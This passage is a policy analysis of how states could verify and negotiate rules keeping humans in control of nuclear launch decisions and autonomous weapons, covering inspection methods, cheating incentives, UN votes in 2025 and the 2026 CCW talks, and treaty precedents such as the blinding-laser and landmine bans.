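Inspectors can count long-range missiles because the missiles are large and built in large factories. They could also count armed drones, but they could not learn from the count whether a person or software chooses the targets. Kallenborn (2025) points out in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* that lethal autonomy may be just a setting on a weapon that people otherwise operate remotely. Autonomous weapons also need no rare material that inspectors could track; hobbyists have built paintball guns that aim and fire by themselves.

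Reading the code would not be enough to verify compliance. Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, expects armed forces to refuse such inspections, and notes that a state could upload a different version soon after the inspectors left. Mittelsteadt adds that even talented engineers often can't decipher software produced by machine learning. Nuclear forces are even more secretive, because an inspector who learned how a launch order is transmitted might also learn how to block or forge one.

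Human control is also hard to verify because it depends on how people use their equipment. Suppose inspectors visit a command post on Monday and find two officers spending five minutes reviewing each strike. By Friday, their commander may have told them to take ten seconds. A second inspection of the equipment would not detect the change.

The United States and Russia have already made a nuclear promise that depended on software. In January 1994, Presidents Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin agreed to stop aiming strategic missiles at each other's countries. According to the Federation of American Scientists, three of the four American missile types then held no target data and the fourth was aimed at the open ocean, but crews could retarget them all in seconds to minutes. Feiveson (2000), in *How to lengthen the nuclear fuse*, wrote instead that the missiles kept their wartime targets in memory.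 Either way, the change was easy to reverse, and critics complained that nobody could verify it (Arms Control Association, *Yeltsin Offers Confusing Detargeting Pledge*, 1997). *Strategic Detargeting*, in The Moscow Times, argued that the pledge still made accidental war less likely. A launch ban could reduce the risk of accidents in the same way if states kept it.

Much recent research on verifying AI agreements, such as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), covers limits on building powerful general-purpose models. Building these models requires large data centres, whose locations intelligence agencies probably already know, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Verifying rules for military AI is a different problem, because a drone can recognise a tank with a small model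 on a single chip, and an automatic launch system might need no modern AI at all.

### Germs, gas and missiles

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans germ weapons but has no inspectors. Soon after signing it, the Soviet Union expanded a secret programme that eventually employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed tainted meat. Western governments suspected the truth but had no right to visit the plant. Russia did not acknowledge the programme until 1992.

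In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026) fear that military AI will follow the same path, because states can develop it on civilian hardware and switch a model from logistics to targeting. The comparison fits drones better than nuclear launch systems, which only nine states could build and which must connect to missiles at some point.

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 has inspectors, who work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). They have verified the destruction of every stockpile that members declared, but Syria's declaration was incomplete. Syria joined in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus, and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. In 2017 its air force used sarin again, in the town of Khan Shaykhun. OPCW staff had been reporting gaps in Syria's declaration for years. After President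 Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024, they estimated that the chemical weapons programme might have involved more than 100 sites, several times the number he had declared.

Members could have demanded a "challenge inspection", a short-notice visit to any site, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that no member has ever done so. One likely reason is that a visit that found nothing would help a cheating state look innocent. Inspectors still removed most of Syria's chemical arsenal, and investigators later established who had used sarin. But the consequences were weak, with Syria losing its voting rights in the OPCW in 2021, four years after the Khan Shaykhun attack.

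Missile treaties had the best inspections. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles. American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory and X-rayed some of its shipments, because part of a permitted missile looked much like part of a banned one. Under New START, a 2010 treaty on long-range weapons, each side could inspect the other up to 18 times a year and count the warheads on a missile while covers hid their design. Someone inspecting an AI system would need a similar way to confirm one fact about it without seeing the rest.

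The United States left the INF Treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile, and New START expired in February 2026 without a successor. Wan and colleagues studied 128 arms control agreements and found that nearly 40% had no oversight. Governments made 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the following decade. A convention written now would therefore need the kind of inspections that governments have largely stopped agreeing to, for a technology that is harder to inspect.

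### What each method would reveal

#### Declarations and exchanges

The easiest method is for states to report their own practices. The Future of Life Institute framework calls for the five recognised nuclear powers to publish their doctrines, including how they use AI in nuclear command. The Arms Control Association wants military officials to report regularly on AI tools in nuclear operations, with independent audits.

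A government can leave facts out of a declaration or lie in it, so declarations are most useful when they are specific enough to be disproved. A promise of "appropriate human control" is too vague for almost any evidence to contradict. But if a state declares that no data connection runs from its warning computers to its launch system, one defector or leaked contract could prove it wrong.

Exchanges on procedures would reveal more. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) finds that each country has its own understanding of human control. Officers from two countries could work through a hypothetical false alarm together and learn, for example, whether one side counts the power to interrupt as control. But a country that wanted to cheat could describe its everyday procedure honestly and leave out an emergency mode.

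States can also review their own systems, as the United States did after 2022. NTI's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* calls for every nuclear-armed country to conduct such reviews, updated for AI. These reviews could find dangerous faults, but if the results are secret, they reassure only the government that ordered them. States could at least publish the tests they apply. Perry World House (2026) points out that commercial standards and testing practices for AI are already partly public, so an agreement could refer to them without exposing classified programmes.

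#### Demonstrations of launch controls

Suppose Russia invites American officers to a command post. The Russians simulate an attack warning and tell the crew to do nothing, and nothing launches. They then cut the post's link to Russia's leaders, and still nothing launches until two officers turn their keys.

This would show that people can operate the post, but not that the missiles have no other way to receive an order. The hosts might have switched off an automatic mode for the day or chosen a post that never had one. Letting the visitors pick the site at short notice would help prevent the hosts from choosing a convenient post, but not from switching off an automatic mode. It would also bring foreign officers close to equipment that no nuclear power wants them to see. Pranay Vaddi, a former White House arms control official, says in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that giving substance to the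 2024 US-Chinese statement would mean understanding how each military is integrating AI, which is "obviously a well-kept secret".

#### Sealed records of human approval

For conventional weapons, the most developed proposal gives up on proving in advance that a weapon cannot act alone. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, would check afterwards whether a person controlled each attack:

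1. The control station records what the operator saw, the commands she gave and a video of her hands on the controls. Physical keys identify her and her commander.
2. Software turns the record into a hash, a short code that no longer matches if anyone alters a single bit of the record. Nobody can reconstruct the record from the code.
3. A sealed device stores the hash and the time. A second device on the weapon logs the moment of firing, which has to come after the command.
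4. Inspectors collect the hashes regularly, while the army keeps the records.
5. Months later, inspectors ask for the records of some attacks, which they pick at random or because something looked suspicious, and check them against the hashes.

Altmann thinks the cost would be negligible because armies already routinely record remote attacks. The scheme would show who approved a strike, on what information and how quickly.

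A sealed record of a strike would not reveal whether the information behind it was true. On 28 February 2026 an American missile destroyed a school in Minab, Iran, and killed 168 people by the Iranian authorities' count. Wan and colleagues, citing a Military Times investigation, say the likely cause was outdated data in the Maven targeting system, which still listed the site as a military compound. A record of such a strike could be complete and authentic, and show that an officer had properly approved it.

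An army could still cheat. The hash proves that nobody has changed a record since it was hashed, but the army could have staged the record or ordered operators to approve whatever the software proposed. It could also fly unregistered drones, or claim that the enemy had destroyed its records. That claim will often be true in wartime, so inspectors couldn't treat every missing record as proof of cheating. Drones that explode on impact also destroy any records they carry. Altmann would have them send their data back just before the attack, but jamming can cut that link, as it often does in Ukraine.

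#### Inspection after an incident

Investigators can also examine crashed drones, and Kallenborn suggests looking for flight logs, images and chips. A drone that had no means of receiving commands very probably acted autonomously, while one without a specialised AI chip probably did not. Finding such a chip is only weak evidence of autonomy, because a drone with terminal guidance may carry one too.

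A drone's behaviour can also suggest that it chose its own targets, for example if it reacts too fast for a human or if a swarm splits into more groups than operators could plausibly direct. But drones following pre-programmed routes can look coordinated without choosing any targets, and an army can build its drones to erase their data or destroy themselves. The enemy will usually hold the wreckage and has a motive to allege a violation, so a neutral laboratory would have to show that nobody had tampered with it.

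Inspections after a nuclear launch would be pointless, but inspectors could usefully investigate a near miss. If a false alarm had put a country's missiles on alert, they could check its logs to see whether software or an officer had raised the alert level, though few governments would hand over those logs.

#### Controls that need a human hand

Engineers could build the weapon so that it cannot fire without an operator's approval, rather than just record approvals. Mittelsteadt proposes inspecting only the part that releases the weapon and treating everything else as a closed box that might contain AI. Inspectors would assume that AI could send any command that comes from the box, so the weapon passes if a firing command can come only from a circuit that they can trace back to an operator's switch. The army can keep its navigation and targeting software secret.

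A country could cheat by hiding a second firing circuit, installing new parts after the inspection, or having a machine press the switch. To catch later changes, Mittelsteadt suggests comparing the hash of the installed code with that of the approved code and monitoring the faint radiation that electronics give off as they run, but says both ideas need more research. Even a compliant weapon would have a military drawback, because jamming would stop it from firing.

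Nuclear weapons already have locks that prevent anyone from arming them without the right code. But a program could enter the code as well as a person could, so the rule would also have to keep the code out of any computer connected to the warning system. Inspectors could check a command post for such a connection more easily than they could judge how carefully its crew thinks, but they could never be certain they had found every connection.

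Torges (2026), in *Single points of failure in military AI command*, explains that leaders tend to welcome safeguards that stop outsiders from giving orders, because these protect their own control, but often resist rules that require someone else to agree.

### When cheating pays

ICRAC's *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, from a group of scientists who campaign against such weapons, argues that sealed records should be "a sufficient deterrent". Whether that is true depends on more than the records. A government that considers only its own advantage will cheat if

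G > p × L

where G is what it gains by cheating, p is the chance that others detect it, and L is what it loses if they do. Detection deters only if p is greater than G / L.

To illustrate the nuclear ban with invented numbers, a leader who fears a surprise attack might value a secret automatic retaliation system at 10 and put the harm from exposure, through sanctions and lost allies, at 50. The chance of detection would have to exceed 20% to deter him, but it might be only 5% for a few lines of code in the country's most secret network. At 5%, the penalty would have to exceed 200. Another leader who sees the same system as a threat to her own authority, and values it at −5, would comply even without monitoring.

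For the drone rule, suppose an army lets its drones choose their own targets in 1% of many thousands of attacks, and inspectors examine 100 sealed records at random. If every record is honest, the inspectors have about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of finding at least one illegal attack. If the army can claim to have lost half of the incriminating records without consequences, the chance falls to 39%.

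| Case | Gain | Penalty if caught | Chance of detection | Expected penalty | Does cheating pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear ban, fearful leader | 10 | 50 | 5% | 2.5 | Yes |
| Nuclear ban, leader who wants to keep control | −5 | 50 | 5% | 2.5 | No |
| Drone rule, complete records | 10 | 20 | 63% | 12.7 | No |
| Drone rule, half the incriminating records lost | 10 | 20 | 39% | 7.9 | Yes |
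| Drone rule, army that is losing a war | 30 | 20 | 100% | 20 | Yes |

In the last row, inspectors catch every violation and the army cheats anyway, because winning matters more to it than the penalty. Better inspection would help only if it were fast enough to take away the gain as well, which was Nitze's point. An army would then cheat only if (1 − p) × G > p × L, and a detection rate above 60% would deter even the losing army. Altmann's scheme can't take away the gain, because inspectors would wait months, perhaps a year, before asking for records. Armies might accept the scheme because the delay keeps useful information from the enemy, but the delay also lets a cheat keep whatever it won on the battlefield.

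The penalty is the other weak point. The review of 53 treaties found that hardly any treaties outside trade and finance specify one, and Syria's case suggests that governments are slow to improvise one. Sealed drone records therefore seem more likely to deter occasional cheating by an army that cares about its reputation than a deliberate policy of cheating in a war for survival.

### Does the launch ban enforce itself?

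The second row of the nuclear example supports an argument that a launch ban needs almost no verification, because leaders would obey it to keep the launch decision for themselves. The commentator in AI Frontiers thinks authoritarian rulers are even less inclined than elected ones to give up that decision. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also heads the Communist Party, can authorize a launch. The commentator also cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals published by China's military, none of which involved AI for nuclear decisions.

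States have obeyed some bans without inspectors. Gubrud and Altmann cite the bans on expanding bullets and blinding lasers, though armies had little need for either. A state would also gain less by secretly breaking the launch ban than by hiding missiles. Extra missiles might help it win a war, but an automatic launch system adds no missiles. A state that keeps its own officers in charge therefore loses little if a rival cheats. It would still face the risk of an accident, but building a similar system would not reduce that risk. Chris McGuire, a former American official who appears on ChinaTalk, says that automating the decision would add substantial risk for minimal benefit.

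But McGuire is talking about the United States. He thinks Russia might prefer an automated system because its leaders trust their people less to carry out a launch order, especially after a strike that killed the leadership. For a ruler with that fear, automation lets him keep control of the decision by ensuring that his wishes are carried out after his death. The British experiments suggest that an automated threat may also bring some bargaining advantage.

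Russia's statements are only partly reassuring. Su and colleagues quote the commander of its missile forces as saying that replacing a human in the decision to use nuclear weapons is "currently impractical", because even the technology his forces are introducing for routine tasks is not fully worked out. That reason could disappear as the technology improves. The Chinese procurement study is weak evidence too, since a military would probably not reveal a secret launch system in a public request for proposals.

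Leaders' desire for control is also clearest for the first launch. McGuire expects that once nuclear war has begun, AI will probably make many decisions, possibly including whether to use more nuclear weapons. Vaddi imagines a president approving an overall plan and autonomous systems then striking the individual targets. A ban that required a human decision for every weapon would conflict with military plans that a ban on AI starting a nuclear war would allow.

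The argument is therefore convincing for governments that trust their officers and expect to survive a first strike, but much weaker for those most tempted to automate. Inspectors are unlikely to find a hidden launch program, so reducing the temptation may be more practical. For example, protected command posts and backup crews make retaliation reliable without automating it. Rivals could also help by agreeing not to target each other's nuclear command networks, although that promise would be hard to verify too.

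## What governments have pledged, voted for and blocked

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have promised in some form to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons in human hands, which should be an easy promise to make if their leaders have their own reasons to do so. But when the UN General Assembly demanded human control of nuclear command systems in December 2025, none of the nine voted in favour. Many governments want a binding treaty on autonomous weapons or are open to one, but in November 2026 Russia would not accept even the word "negotiate".

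### Nuclear pledges since 2022

The three Western nuclear powers were the first to pledge to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons. In June 2022 Britain promised to maintain human political control of its nuclear weapons "at all times", however it used AI. That August, Britain, France and the United States issued a joint paper for the review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the 1968 treaty that recognises five nuclear powers and bars its other members from acquiring nuclear weapons. In it, they promised "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use, according to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*.

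This pledge goes further than a ban on AI-initiated launch because "informing" covers warnings and advice. How much further it goes depends on what counts as control, which the three governments did not define. The United States included the same commitment in its February 2023 declaration on military AI, but left it out of the revised version that other countries endorsed that November.

American law has a narrower version. In its defence act for fiscal year 2025, Congress declared it US policy that AI "should not compromise" the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to execute a president's nuclear decisions. The clause creates no offence, and it concerns what happens after the president has decided. In May 2026 the Trump administration returned to the wider wording and promised to keep a human in the loop "in all cases" for informing and executing those decisions. The same administration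 opposes most international rules on AI, so its officials probably see this one as serving American interests.

In May 2024, US State Department official Paul Dean invited China and Russia to match the Western pledges (The Japan Times, 2024). China partly did so six months later, when Xi and Biden affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia told the 2026 NPT conference that human involvement and judgement play "a decisive role" in its nuclear forces. This statement describes current practice more than it commits Russia to anything, and it could still allow software a large role. India's foreign secretary said in February 2026 that nuclear decisions "will remain under human control". Pakistan supports the principle and urges all nuclear-armed states to endorse it.

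According to the Arms Control Association, the major nuclear powers had not agreed on definitions as of July 2026 and were not holding talks on how to put the principle into practice.

### The vote of December 2025

Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati, Malta and Mexico led the first General Assembly resolution on AI in nuclear command, according to fundsforNGOs' *Understanding the UN's Groundbreaking Resolution on AI in Nuclear Command Systems* (2025). None of the six has nuclear weapons, though other countries once tested theirs in Kazakhstan and Kiribati. The Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions.

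In *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), UN General Assembly members demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems. They also urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies confirming that these systems will not "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use.

France explained the three Western votes against the resolution in its *Explanation of vote* (2025), which it also delivered for Britain and the United States. Its one-sentence objection was that the resolution did not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits of AI. The next sentence repeated the three countries' 2022 pledge almost word for word.

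The objection has some basis, because the only benefits the resolution mentions concern nuclear disarmament, such as better verification, and not earlier or more accurate warning. But according to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), Switzerland made a similar criticism and still voted in favour, while Japan abstained because it wanted a better balance of risks and opportunities. The omission of other benefits therefore does not fully explain why the three countries voted against a demand so close to their own promise.

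RSIS, a research school in Singapore, suggests that the nuclear powers were guarding against the expectations that even a non-binding resolution can create. The resolution asks them to publish policies and, voluntarily, tell other states how they implement those policies, while their own pledges leave them free to decide what to disclose.

According to RSIS, Russia gave a different reason, which was that the discussion was premature until the nuclear-armed states had held it among themselves. Pakistan, which abstained, argued that the text overlooked risks outside command systems and differences in how nuclear-armed states run those systems. Egypt's delegate complained that Mexico had already made the draft much less ambitious in order to win over the nuclear powers, who "still elected to turn their back".

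The Assembly also voted that day on a broader resolution about military AI and on a third about autonomous weapons. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists the countries that opposed each resolution or abstained. In the table, a dash means the country did neither.

| State | Its own position on nuclear decisions | AI in nuclear command (118 to 9) | Military AI (167 to 5) | Autonomous weapons (164 to 6) |
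|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Human in the loop for informing and executing | Against | Against | Against |
| Russia | Humans play "a decisive role" | Against | Against | Against |
| China | Human control over the decision to use | Abstained | – | Abstained |
| Britain | Human political control at all times | Against | – | – |
| France | Human control for informing and executing | Against | – | – |
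| India | Decisions remain under human control | Abstained | – | – |
| Pakistan | Supports the principle | Abstained | – | – |
| Israel | No known pledge | Against | Against | Against |
| North Korea | No known pledge | Against | Against | Against |

Britain and France opposed only the nuclear text, but the United States and Russia opposed all three. The US opposition partly reflected a change of government. The United States had voted for a similar resolution on military AI in 2024, but in 2025 its delegation warned of "a global governance regime" with centralised control over a critical technology (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). The delegation also called UN decisions on the future of AI "a gross violation of national sovereignty" (Bjertén and Varella, 2025, *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*).

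The 164 votes for the resolution on autonomous weapons overstate support for a treaty. Members asked the CCW only to finish the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations", a request that a government could support while opposing binding rules.

### Nuclear diplomacy in 2026

The Assembly put AI in nuclear command on its agenda again for autumn 2026. Governments had two other chances to discuss it before then. One was the NPT review conference that spring, which failed to address AI and nuclear weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *Emerging Technologies and the NPT* (2026). The Western powers had made their joint pledge in the same forum four years earlier, and the five recognised nuclear powers already meet their critics there.

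In June, UN members held a three-day exchange in Geneva on military AI. Many participants wanted humans to make nuclear decisions, but the United States did not attend and Russia's representative was "adamantly opposed" to any binding measures, the Arms Control Association reported. In November, a General Assembly committee voted 79 to 57, with 42 abstentions, to adopt a Russian resolution on governing AI, but the resolution's sponsors had left out military uses, according to Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026).

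Trump and Xi made more progress, at least in words, when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Bessent said on television the next day that the two presidents had agreed that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. He added that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

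These are two different rules. The first would apply to a drone that attacks a single soldier, but the second probably would not, because killing one soldier is hardly a major military action. Both would apply to a nuclear launch. The understanding covers more than the 2024 statement, which was only about nuclear weapons, but requiring humans to be "involved" is weaker than requiring them to have control. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither government has explained how the understanding will work. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

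Two weeks after Shenzhen, the parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons also called for human control. Their call covers early-warning systems as well as command and control, so it applies to an earlier stage of the decision than the 2024 US-Chinese statement does. Almost 150 countries attended their conference as parties, signatories or observers, but all nine nuclear-armed states boycotted it, according to an Associated Press report carried by the radio station WGAU.

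### Signatures at the military AI summits

Governments have also sought signatures for voluntary principles on lethal force. The Netherlands and South Korea started a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in 2023. At the second, in Seoul in September 2024, about 60 countries, including the United States, Britain, France and Pakistan, endorsed a "Blueprint for Action", but China did not. The blueprint included the Western formula on informing and executing nuclear decisions, so dozens of states without nuclear weapons have endorsed that formula too.

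At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries attending signed the declaration. Neither the United States nor China did. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, compared the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which governments want responsible limits but fear accepting them while their adversaries do not.

The fall from about 60 signatures to 35 is a bad sign for voluntary rules, though the two documents differed, so the drop does not show how many governments changed their minds. The absence of the United States is more informative, because a non-binding declaration with no inspections is about the least a government could accept, and the United States had accepted one in Seoul under the previous president.

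### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference, held in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026, was the best chance so far to start work on a treaty. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had set 2026 as the deadline for starting negotiations. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028, and about a dozen states wanted it within a year.

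Tariq Rauf, a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency, told Deen (2026), in *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, that Russia blocked the conference's agenda on the first day in a dispute over the European Union's right to speak, and that delegates met informally all week.

The most detailed account of the drafts is Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but the quoted wording lets readers judge the changes for themselves:

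| When | What governments would do | What they would produce |
|---|---|---|
| Before the conference | Negotiate | A legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate" | A "protocol" or an "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate | A "framework protocol" to specify and codify existing law, with new rules "where appropriate" |
| Friday night | Negotiate | A protocol, then an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements" |
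| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus" | An instrument, "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus" | An instrument |

By Friday afternoon the majority was already bargaining over a "framework protocol", a term few delegates understood because the CCW is itself a framework with separate protocols. The concessions that followed removed the guarantee of a binding result, but Russia still objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Its head of delegation reportedly said he had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind.

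The loss of the word "negotiate" from the CCW mandate may matter less than campaigners fear. In 2019, on Russia's initiative, the General Assembly set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and it adopted the finished treaty in 2024. The loss of "protocol" did more damage, because the CCW mandate names only an "instrument" as its goal, while the cybercrime mandate named a convention.

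Under the compromise, the CCW's group of experts will work on the instrument in 2027 and 2028, then recommend whether it should be binding. The decision will again need consensus, so Russia or the United States could take part for two years, help weaken the text and still reject a protocol at the end.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that the glass could be half full or half empty, according to the Associated Press's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Switzerland, which presided, called it a step forward given the consensus rule. They have a point, because the CCW now has a mandate to produce something after more than a decade of discussion. But the result was a defeat compared with what most governments had asked for on Monday.

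### What each side argues

**Russia** maintains that existing humanitarian law already governs autonomous weapons and that any discussion must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests, Jurist reported. In a 2024 submission to the UN, it accepted human control as "an important constraint" but opposed putting several terms into international agreements, including "meaningful human control" and "predictability, reliability, traceability, explainability", because they have no clear legal definition. According to delegates, the text adopted in September 2026 no longer included the last four terms.

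Russia is right that the terms are undefined, but negotiators normally define terms while writing a treaty. Its objection would be more convincing if it proposed definitions instead of leaving each state to choose its own methods of control.

**The United States** prefers voluntary norms to a treaty. It did under earlier presidents too, so the Trump administration's hostility to UN rules on AI explains only part of US resistance at the CCW. American officials can argue that voluntary norms are easier to revise as technology changes, but the United States has also stopped supporting some of the voluntary texts.

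**China** has said since 2018 that it would support a ban on fully autonomous lethal weapons, but it defines them so narrowly that the ban would affect few, if any, real weapons. For example, a weapon would have to be impossible to stop once started and able to learn in ways that exceed human expectations. China could therefore support such a ban and keep developing the drones that most other governments have in mind when they discuss one. In a November 2025 white paper, it also wrote that humans must "take the ultimate responsibility" and that relevant weapons must stay under human control.

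**India** has argued that the CCW is the right forum and that a binding instrument would be premature. It voted against the General Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023, but neither voted against nor abstained in 2025. This change does not mean that India would accept a treaty.

**Israel** argues that existing law is adequate and that more autonomy could make attacks more precise and spare civilians. It also says the discussion belongs in the CCW, where it has a veto.

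The pro-treaty group replies that governments wrote the laws of war with human decisions in mind, not automated targeting. By the middle of the conference, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to one. If all 98 belong to the CCW, they make up about 77% of its 128 parties, more than the two-thirds majority that many treaty conferences require. However, some of the states that are only open to an instrument might drop out once negotiators discussed specific weapons. Pakistan, which has nuclear weapons and a large army, also pressed for a decision, so support is not limited to countries that would give up little under a treaty.

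**Humanitarian bodies** want a treaty soon, while autonomous weapons are still uncommon. The Red Cross repeated its call for binding rules after the conference, and Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, warned that the weapons could soon become widely accessible. According to activists cited by the Associated Press, drones that strike independently have appeared in a few conflicts but not yet on a large scale. That supports acting soon, because an army can more easily give up a weapon it has not yet organised itself around.

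### When consensus worked: blinding lasers

The CCW has banned a new weapon before. In October 1995 its members adopted a protocol against lasers designed to blind people permanently. A Chinese company had recently begun to advertise such a weapon. The Red Cross and Human Rights Watch had campaigned for the ban. The Pentagon, which had been developing lasers that could damage eyesight, changed its policy only weeks before the vote. China, Russia, the United States, India and Israel eventually joined the protocol.

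The ban on blinding lasers is the best evidence that a consensus forum can act before a weapon spreads. But it was an easier case for three reasons. Armies had hardly used the lasers, so nobody had to give up a weapon they relied on. They could keep lasers for measuring distance and guiding bombs, even though these can also harm eyes. And a blinding laser does little that a bullet can't, whereas an autonomous drone can keep working through jamming that would often stop a piloted one.

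The Red Cross's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people comes closest to the laser protocol, because it prohibits only one use and leaves anti-tank drones legal. But armies fighting large numbers of infantry may want the banned weapons much more than they wanted the lasers. Of the convention's three parts, the ban on AI-initiated launch fits the laser precedent best, because no government is known to operate such a system and most see little use for one. However, it could not be added to the CCW, which covers only conventional weapons.

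### Leaving the room: landmines

Governments that wanted to ban anti-personnel mines met the same obstacle in the CCW. In May 1996 its members agreed on restrictions but not a ban. That October, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited every willing government to return to Ottawa a year later to sign a treaty banning the mines. Negotiators met in Oslo under rules that allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote, and they refused the exceptions the United States wanted, including one for Korea. In December 1997, 122 states signed the treaty.

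The mine ban treaty achieved a good deal without the largest military powers. Its parties have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and open trade in mines has almost stopped. The United States never joined, but for years it limited its use of mines. Supporters of a similar process for autonomous weapons hope that a treaty would also put pressure on countries outside it, and that manufacturers would lose customers.

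Recent withdrawals from the treaty count against this hope. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland gave notice in 2025, and all five had left by February 2026. They cited defence needs, a changed security environment and Russia's war on Ukraine. All five border Russia, which never joined. Ukraine announced that it was suspending its obligations, which the treaty does not allow.

Bjertén and Varella, who write for a peace organisation, object that states cannot choose when to follow humanitarian treaties, and that mines harm civilians in peace and war alike. They are particularly worried about Ukraine's suspension, because it could encourage other states to pause their obligations when people most need the protection. These are good arguments about what governments should do, but the withdrawals suggest that states are most likely to leave a ban when they face a powerful neighbour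 that isn't bound by it.

A treaty on autonomous weapons would have the same weakness, and it would probably appear sooner. Russia is unlikely to join, and the countries nearest to it expect drones to be central to their defence. Poland abstained on the Assembly's resolution in 2025. Banning a narrower set of weapons would partly remedy this, because frontline states could keep drones that attack tanks and artillery.

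Despite the withdrawals, the landmine treaty has not failed. About 160 states remain in it, and the mines its parties destroyed in the quarter-century before the withdrawals cannot injure anyone. Removing software would be easier to reverse, because a government that left a treaty on autonomous weapons could restore a deleted targeting function in an afternoon.

### Where governments could write the convention

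Governments still have to choose between forums that include the military powers and forums those powers cannot block. The CCW includes them but gives each one a veto. Its current mandate also does not cover nuclear weapons, or rogue AI that has no connection to a conventional weapon.

**The General Assembly** could take on all three parts. In December 2016, 113 states voted there to convene the conference that wrote the nuclear ban treaty. The resolution on AI in nuclear command received 118 votes, so a majority for a similar conference is conceivable, although some states that supported the resolution would not vote to start negotiations. All nine nuclear-armed states would probably ignore the resulting treaty, leaving it binding only on states without nuclear weapons, but it could still help to stigmatise automated launch.

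**A stand-alone conference** would suit the rules on lethal force better, because many states without nuclear weapons build or buy military drones. Its organisers could admit only governments that accept the goal, and those governments could decide by vote. Rauf told Deen that the most committed states are increasingly prepared to leave the CCW if it stays blocked, but that much depends on whether the talks of 2027 and 2028 produce anything. A mandate that runs until 2028 gives hesitant governments a reason to wait. If the pro-treaty group waits too, armies may have bought the weapons by then.

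**A US-Chinese agreement** on nuclear launches that other states could join later looks more promising. The United States has voted against UN resolutions on military AI, but its presidents have reached two understandings with Xi on human control or involvement. Russia argued against the 2025 resolution that nuclear-armed states should talk first, so it might accept a small forum more readily, though it could also use the argument only to delay.

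The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 is a precedent. After years of failed talks, American, British and Soviet negotiators finished it in Moscow in under two weeks, then opened it to all states. More than 100 joined, but France and China did not, and kept testing in the atmosphere. The three governments could detect most forbidden tests from a distance, which nobody could do with forbidden launch software.

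The United States and China could begin by writing down the launch rule in the words their presidents used in 2024 and inviting the other seven nuclear-armed states to sign. They could do this without first agreeing on the definition of an autonomous weapon. They also would not have to accept a text written by countries that want to abolish their arsenals, and all nine nuclear-armed states have so far refused to accept such a text. But an agreement between the two would depend on their relations, and China has suspended military talks before. It would also leave out Russia, which has the Perimeter system, unless Russia chose to join.

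The same two governments could build a wider duty to warn on their new incident channel, opening it first to countries whose networks an American or Chinese AI system is likely to reach. Australia would have reason to ask to join, because it waited 83 days for an email.
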